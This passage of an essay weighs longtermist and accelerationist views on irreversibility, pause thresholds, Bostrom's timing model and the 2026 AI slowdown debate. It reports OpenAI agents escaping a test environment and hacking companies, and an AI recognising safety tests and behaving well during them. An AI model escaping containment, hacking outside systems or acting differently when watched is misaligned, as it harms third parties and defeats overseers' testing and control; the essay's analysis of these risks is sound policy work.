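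MacAskill accepts that some facts about the present should raise the estimate a lot. Everyone still lives on one planet and can talk to everyone else almost instantly. Growth is also unusually fast, and it can't last. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would equal about 10¹⁹ of today's economies for every atom in the galaxy. If a few critical inventions decide the future, people are more likely to make them while technology is advancing quickly. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, though probably not now. If a hundred billion people live over the next thousand years, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher than one in a hundred million.

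He also argued from past experience. Well-educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They knew nothing of most threats to humanity and thought slavery natural. Anyone then who wanted to do good would have done better to leave their money to us. People in 2400 will probably know more than we do, just as we know more than people did in 1600, so we should expect them to be more influential.

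But this assumes that people in 2400 will still be able to act on what they know. If a regime fixes the world's values in 2060, later generations could be much wiser than we are and have no power to change anything. The trend since 1600 can't show that this won't happen, because nobody could lock in values during those centuries. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds important ambiguities in what MacAskill means by "influential".

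Karnofsky describes three possible long-run futures. Governments might fix their societies as they like, competition might fill the galaxy with its most aggressive inhabitants, or people might deliberately keep the future open. If each is equally likely now and this century decides between them, he thinks it could be the most important century even if people keep the future open rather than lock in particular values, because keeping it open would have been the decisive achievement.

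The open future is less secure than the other two. Karnofsky says that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, and that a society that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make it last indefinitely. So even if people keep the future open this century, the next century may face the same decision.

### How far has MacAskill moved?

In 2025 MacAskill sounded much less doubtful. In his Forethought essay, he cites forecasts from the site Metaculus, which at the time gave a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He thinks it's fairly likely that extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and that some people will then try to use it.

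This is still milder than the picture he rejected in 2020, in which a superintelligent AI settles almost everything at once. He estimates that about two thirds of the variance in the future's value will remain in 2100, but losing a third is a lot for one century. If the rest disappeared evenly over the next thousand centuries, this century would remove 500 times as much variance as an average later one. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a claim that one's own time is so special is almost certainly a mistake.

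The two estimates measure different things. Variance can fall because of an accident or a war that nobody knew how to influence, just as the hunter-gatherer's choice was pivotal without being influential. The larger change is in his view of foresight. In 2020 he wrote that people have a poor record of judging which events matter in the long run. In his later essay he claims that some events this century will have lasting effects "of predictable expected value", and he promises concrete actions that people can take now.

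MacAskill defends this by asking sceptics to be consistent. Many people say that nobody can judge the long-run effects of anything except extinction, yet they also want to prevent an AI takeover. A takeover would probably still leave a civilisation, run by AI, so calling that outcome worse means comparing two civilisations over the very long run. He sees no strong reason why people could compare a human civilisation with an AI one but not a world led by the United States with one led by China.

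He's right that the sceptics' position is inconsistent, but they could fix it either by starting to make long-run judgements about the United States and China or by ceasing to make them about AI. The argument doesn't show that anyone makes such judgements well.

### Does the danger ever pass?

Ord's case for the importance of this century rests mostly on risk. He thinks humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the danger is now very high but could fall to a low level if people get through the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". Thorstad argues that Ord's case depends on the danger falling, and that nobody has given good reasons to expect it to.

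In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, without changing later risks adds just a tenth of one century's value, because people who survive this century face a 20% risk again in the next. Higher estimates of risk therefore don't make reducing it more important, contrary to what many people assume.

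The results are very different if the danger is temporary. The table shows how many centuries of value the same cut is worth when the risk stays at 20% per century during the dangerous period and then drops permanently.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
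| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk tiny. *High Risk, Low Reward* considers three reasons to expect this. One is Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But some countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make protecting humanity at most twenty times as important to their governments. Thorstad thinks this is far less than Ord needs.

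Another idea is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they tend to spend more on reducing pollution. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model of this idea treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord worries mainly about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, which they rarely do.

The last reason is settlement in space. Thorstad accepts that it would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of all life on Earth would "find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

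If he's right, extinction is irreversible but survival isn't. At a risk of 20% per century, even if humanity survives this century, it has only about an 11% chance of surviving the next ten. Preventing a catastrophe this century therefore wouldn't secure a long future, but it would still save everyone alive at the time, which is a very good reason to do it.

Thorstad leaves aside one possible answer, that AI might end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. AI might do this by, for example, putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every risk. This may be Ord's best reply, but it's also very close to what Thiel fears. At a later risk of 0.01% per century, humanity would survive for about a million years on average. If the low risk depended on the authority, it or equally careful successors would have to last about that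 long. Better defensive technology might keep some of the risk down instead. Otherwise, a longtermist who relies on this answer needs a kind of lock-in for success to be permanent.

### Can anyone stop a law of physics?

Accelerationists have a different problem with permanence, because they can't consistently reassure people that growth is inevitable and also warn them that regulators could stop it for good. Verdon and his co-author write in their *Notes* that readers can't stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. If that's literally true, nobody needs to fear a permanent freeze. If regulators can stop growth for good, then it depends on politics, and physics doesn't guarantee it.

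Accelerationists could consistently say that rules only slow progress. That would support Andreessen's fear that people will die waiting, but it would give no reason to fear that progress will stop permanently.

Andreessen's manifesto contains a similar tension. He writes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends and keeps spiralling upwards, but he also quotes David Deutsch as saying that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. Perhaps the claim about the machine is meant as encouragement rather than a prediction, since manifestos often talk about the future that way.

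A better reply is that growth is inevitable somewhere, but not necessarily for us. If a hundred planets had civilisations, each with an independent 90% chance of stagnating permanently, the chance that all of them would stagnate is only about 0.003% (0.9¹⁰⁰). At least one would almost certainly keep growing, and it would eventually spread and use most of the available energy. Yet people on any one planet should still expect their own civilisation to stagnate. The physical tendency towards growth could therefore be real even if humanity stagnates permanently.

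This removes the contradiction. It also explains why e/acc would see a world government as so dangerous, since it would put all of humanity on a single trial. But the reply only works if other civilisations exist. Parfit thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, and if so, there is nobody else to carry on.

This also raises the question of why e/acc supporters should care whether the civilisation that keeps growing is human. The *Notes* express no special loyalty to biological life. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth. He also thinks there's a roughly 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth does. These are rough guesses about extinction. If humanity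 survived but stagnated permanently, it would still block any successor species, but it might not stop the aliens. Someone who only wanted growth to happen somewhere could therefore be fairly unconcerned about stagnation on Earth. People who do worry about it presumably care about humanity in particular, as most of us do, and that concern doesn't come from thermodynamics.

Thiel avoids this difficulty because he rejects inevitability. He said on Conversations with Tyler that Calvinists, who believe God has settled everyone's fate in advance, use God as a scapegoat for whatever people do. He complains that they, like people who expect to muddle through, don't trust human beings to think and choose. He would presumably say the same of anyone who left the future to thermodynamics.

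### Are the two camps one ideology?

Some critics think longtermists and accelerationists have much in common despite their quarrel. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word "TESCREAL" for a bundle of related ideas. According to the *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope to use technology to transform human beings, create greater-than-human intelligence or spread through space. "Rationalist" refers to an online community that tries to improve people's reasoning and worries a great deal about AI.

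In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI come largely from the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. They think many of the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI. In a December 2023 article for Truthdig, Torres applied the idea to e/acc, arguing that accelerationists and longtermists want much the same future, with posthuman beings spread across the universe, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

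Ord, MacAskill and Verdon all write about a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth, and all three think a great deal depends on whether this happens. Some critics find that vision unappealing, or think it distracts from people whom AI harms today. They are right that the two camps rarely question it.

But people who share an ideology should agree about what is at stake, and the writers in the table don't agree about irreversibility. Longtermists mostly accept the claim of permanence, while Andreessen and Verdon don't address it and Cowen doubts it. Thiel agrees with the longtermists on more of the four claims than he does with Verdon, even though he opposes the longtermists. Only the claim about choice has broad support in both camps, and most voters also believe it in some form.

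The critics could reply that their claim is about values and history, which the table doesn't test. They also don't say that everyone holds the whole bundle. In notes to its summary of the paper, Globaia says that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. These qualifications make the claim fairer but harder to check, because the critics can treat anyone who disagrees as an exception.

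Members of both camps have objected to being grouped together. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. A longtermist could add that the disagreement about AGI is important, since two people who want the same future will still disagree about whether to build AGI if one of them expects it to end in catastrophe.

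Accelerationists are ruder about it. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" first among the ideas that he thinks have demoralised society. Thiel said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that effective altruists and the rationalists of the East Bay, near San Francisco, are much closer to Calvinism than to reason. He also suggested that effective altruists who try to stop large language models are simply doing what the Chinese Communist Party wants. This hostility makes it unlikely that the two camps are working towards a common plan, though it doesn't prove that they're unrelated, since groups with shared roots can dislike each other intensely.

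Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, the four claims could still be true. Many people with no interest in transhumanism believe that a nuclear war could permanently ruin civilisation, and that belief isn't refuted by the fact that a eugenicist once shared it. Similarly, whether loyal AI could keep a regime in power for a million years depends on how AI and regimes work, not on who first suggested it.

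Some of these thinkers drew on others' work, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same view independently. MacAskill names Ord, Karnofsky and Shulman among the people who most influenced his 2020 paper, and his 2025 essay summarises the case that Shulman made with Finnveden and Riedel. Karnofsky relies partly on informal notes by Riedel. Thiel takes the argument for worldwide policing from Bostrom.

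## What does irreversibility imply about slowing AI down?

People can worry about irreversible steps without accepting all four claims. Even a modest chance that a step will prove permanent is a reason to delay it, provided that people learn something useful in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing land, and the French economist Claude Henry published a version of it the same year.

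Suppose a dam would be worth 60 to the people nearby. If they leave the valley alone, it is worth either 20 or 90, with equal odds, depending on whether a rare plant there contains a useful drug. An official who has to decide today should build, because 60 is more than the average of 55. But if botanists will have an answer next year, she can wait, build if the valley is worth 20, and leave it alone if it's worth 90. Waiting is then worth 75 on average, which is 15 more than building today, before subtracting what people lose by going a year without the dam.

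Longtermists treat building AGI as the irreversible step to delay. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates had so far concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality". Accelerationists can make the same argument for delaying the institutions needed to stop AGI. For Thiel, the step to put off is creating a world government. If both steps are irreversible, option value counts against both. A pause that might become a permanent ban might not preserve the option to build AGI later.

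The argument for waiting also depends on people learning more while they wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn as time passed, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, people might learn about a dangerous system only by building it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that studying the models of that time to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

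### When is a pause worth the risk?

Suppose a good future is worth 1, a bad lock-in 0 and permanent stagnation 0.1. Suppose also that building AGI now carries a 20% risk of a bad lock-in, and that a pause would cut that risk to 10% but has some chance q of never ending.

Building now is worth 0.8 on average. The pause is worth 0.9 if it ends and 0.1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.9 − 0.8q. So pausing is better only if q is below 12.5%. More generally, it is better if

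q < (r₀ − r₁ − c) / (1 − r₁ − s)

where r₀ is the risk of building now, r₁ the risk after a pause, s the value of permanent stagnation and c the cost of the delay. The table changes the example one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Pausing is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| The pause cuts the risk only to 18% | 2.8% |
| The pause cuts the risk to 5% | 17.6% |
| Building now has a 50% risk, and the pause halves it | 38.5% |
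| Building now has a 2% risk, and the pause halves it | 1.1% |
| Permanent stagnation is worth 0 | 11.1% |
| Permanent stagnation is worth 0.5 | 25% |
| A bad lock-in is worth −1 | 28.6% |
| The delay costs 0.02 | 10% |
| The delay costs 0.05 | 6.3% |

Setting the value of the good future at 10 lowers the threshold only to 11.2%. The threshold depends far more on how much risk the pause removes. If researchers would learn almost nothing during a pause, even a small chance of the pause becoming permanent is too much to justify it.

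The camps disagree about nearly every input. Someone who thinks AGI is quite safe is in the 2% row and should accept hardly any chance of a permanent ban. Thiel's argument is mainly about q, and Andreessen's is about c, which the two camps measure very differently. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies slip out of reach, ten years of delay would put about one part in 500 million of the reachable universe out of reach, so c is practically zero. But about 170,000 people die every day, which over ten years adds up to about 7.6% of everyone now alive. If AGI would have saved them all, c is roughly 0.076 and the threshold drops to about 3%.

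A pause counts towards q only if it is permanent and worldwide. One that ends after fifty years, as the American ban on supersonic flight nearly did, belongs under c. Past bans give little reason to think that a pause in one country would last forever while rivals kept going. A worldwide pause with strong enforcement is harder to judge because nobody has tried one.

### Bostrom's operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to wait for superintelligence if only people alive today count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will.

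In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, their risk of dying each year stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

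That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. If it starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 85%, a relative gain of about 6%. That exceeds the 2.5% of people who die during the year at his assumed death rate. The gain shrinks with each further year and drops below 2.5% in the fourth, so the best delay is three years, which brings the risk down to about 8%.

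In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future, or valuing the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth, usually lengthens the best delay. Expecting a much better life after AGI shortens it.

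The assumed death rate is too high, which exaggerates the harm of short delays. One in 40 a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today are young enough to have decades left to live. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the example is six or seven years instead of three.

Once someone has a system that is ready to launch, researchers can study it directly. He expects this to bring a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then a slower but still productive year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

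*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and finds that pausing earlier helps more. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start raises the chance of getting through safely by about 12%, or 29% if companies move their research computers to safety work. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts. After about 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and new knowledge can prevent little of the remaining risk. The paper acknowledges that stronger models could make later safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, which could reverse the result. A government choosing when to pause would therefore need to know how quickly safety research improves as models do, and nobody has measured that well.

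Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security could move AI into secret military projects and make a coup easier. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead suddenly when it ends. Enforcement could need a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He gives no probabilities, so his list can't be used to estimate q, but it shows that one badly designed pause could lead to both outcomes the two camps fear.

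By Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, never building AI would probably count as permanent stagnation, since a technologically mature civilisation could build artificial minds. But in 2003 he argued that very long delays can be worth it for the sake of future generations if they make extinction less likely. His new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out. In a preface on the forum LessWrong, he says he had planned to cover them and that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

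That omission matters because people who haven't been born yet would bear most of the harm from a permanent mistake. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is too simple, because Bostrom recommends a pause before launch, though accelerationists could still quote the 97% figure.

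### The slowdowns of 2026

Until 2026, pausing AI development was mostly a subject for open letters and philosophy papers. That July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

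The letter asked for the option to pause, and left open whether to use it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read it this way and favour steps that would do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that governments that don't prepare may later have to slow AI by "much worse mechanisms". A frightened government without good tools might well choose cruder controls. But the same tools would make a permanent ban easier to enforce, so having the option to pause probably raises q a little as well.

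In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with government help, and that the United States try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He said that pacing didn't mean halting training. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman agreed but Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September Trump hosted the signing of the White House accord, in which AI companies pledged internal controls and voluntary outside audits. The Townhall opinion column *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), which calls Trump "the tech accelerationist", welcomed the accord as a defeat for the slowdown.

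On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the delay could be longer if safety work goes badly. In an essay published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The period would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Representative Greg Casar answered that merely slowing down was too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

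The table compares these steps with the treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the strongest critics of AI development, propose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Step | Who could undo it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI, which paused its largest training run for only a few weeks | One company |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | One company |
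| White House accord | Any company that signed | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress | The most advanced AI companies in the United States |
| Casar and Sanders's ban | A later Congress | AI developers in the United States |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | The governments that joined | Ideally every country |

None of the steps taken so far creates a world authority, and the companies could reverse all of them within weeks. Even a nominally permanent law lasts only until Congress repeals it, though the close referendums suggest that repeal could take a very long time. Thiel's fear applies more to the treaty, which Bostrom notes would have unlimited duration, although its goal seems to be to reach superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

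Not all accelerationists oppose these measures. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his view as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee giving his own opinion, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. He fears that alarm about self-improving AI will lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show how far he shares the fear of stagnation and how much of his objection is about China.

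### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most advanced AI. He accuses them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and says that if they won't slow down without new rules, they are trying to capture the regulator. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the vice president calling the companies' request for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse".

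A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. An agreement between companies would solve this, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might forbid one. So Sacks is asking the two companies to do separately what they might not be allowed to agree on. The duopoly he describes also looks less secure than he suggests, since Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

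Anthropic then did some of what he asked by delaying its next model without waiting for a law. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to do the company serious harm.

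In a post on X, Amodei rejects the choice between handing AI to a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He thinks equating regulation with capture is too simple, and notes that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. His proposed law would apply only to the most advanced companies and would leave them liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. This answers Sacks's complaint that the companies want government approval to replace product liability.

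These are good answers to the charge that the law would crush small start-ups, but they are weaker for a start-up that wants to catch up. If the government stops everyone from training models above some level of ability, whoever is ahead on that day stays ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this complaint. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. That is close to Thiel's worry, on a national scale. As with Thiel's investments, the motive matters little, because anyone can check who a draft law covers, who can extend it and when it ends.

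### Designing a pause that can end

A **sunset clause** makes a law expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Many old laws seem to stay in force because nobody revisits them, but a law with a sunset clause would expire if nobody did. This would lower q, but not to zero, since lawmakers can keep renewing the law. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

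Each renewal of a pause also needs its own justification. In the original example, a first pause cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. A second pause that would cut the risk only to 9% is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 1.2%. Lawmakers should therefore ask for stronger evidence at each renewal, though frightened lawmakers may accept weaker evidence instead.

A pause with a fixed end date can also end while the danger is unchanged. The alternative is a **trigger for resuming**, such as a set of safety tests that a model has to pass. Bostrom's paper supports this approach. When he adds tests to his model, the best policy allows a quick launch if a system keeps passing and a longer delay if it keeps failing. Amodei similarly wants a law to block models above certain ability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, but he hasn't proposed values for the thresholds.

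The tests would have to catch dangerous systems but still be possible to pass. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time. If the law required five passes in a row, that system would pass 59% of the time. If it required fifty, the same system would almost never pass, but a system with only a 1% risk would also fail about 40% of the time. A nervous agency could turn a pause into a ban by raising the number of passes required. An AI may also recognise a real test and behave well during it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers couldn't say whether it was safe.

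**Several independent regulators** can guard against a reckless launch or against stagnation, depending on how their decisions combine. Suppose ten regulators each have a 20% chance of refusing a new model. If a company needs permission from all ten, it gets it about 11% of the time, which suits people who fear a reckless launch. If it needs permission from only one, it is practically certain to get it, which suits people who fear stagnation. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, so that American states could be stricter but not more lenient, which is closer to requiring permission from all ten.

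Majority voting is a better compromise. If five regulators each judge a model wrongly 10% of the time, in either direction, a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. This works only if their mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same evaluators, they are little better than one. Sacks claims that METR, the best-known outside evaluator, is too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Even someone who thinks he is wrong about METR could want each regulator to use a different evaluator.

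The most dangerous tool for a pause is probably a treaty that AI enforces. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine rival states building such an AI together. It would make cheating very hard, but it might also make the treaty impossible to end. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI-enforced treaty cut the risk of a bad lock-in to 5% but had a 20% chance of becoming permanent, while an ordinary treaty cut the risk to 10% and had a 5% chance of becoming permanent. With the values used earlier, the ordinary treaty would be worth 0.86, but the AI-enforced treaty would be worth only 0.78, less than the 0.8 from building now without a treaty.

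Governments could therefore let AI watch data centres and report violations, but leave people to decide how to respond. They could also refuse to give any AI the goal of preserving the treaty, and let countries withdraw after giving notice. But a country might then withdraw in order to build what the treaty restricts. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
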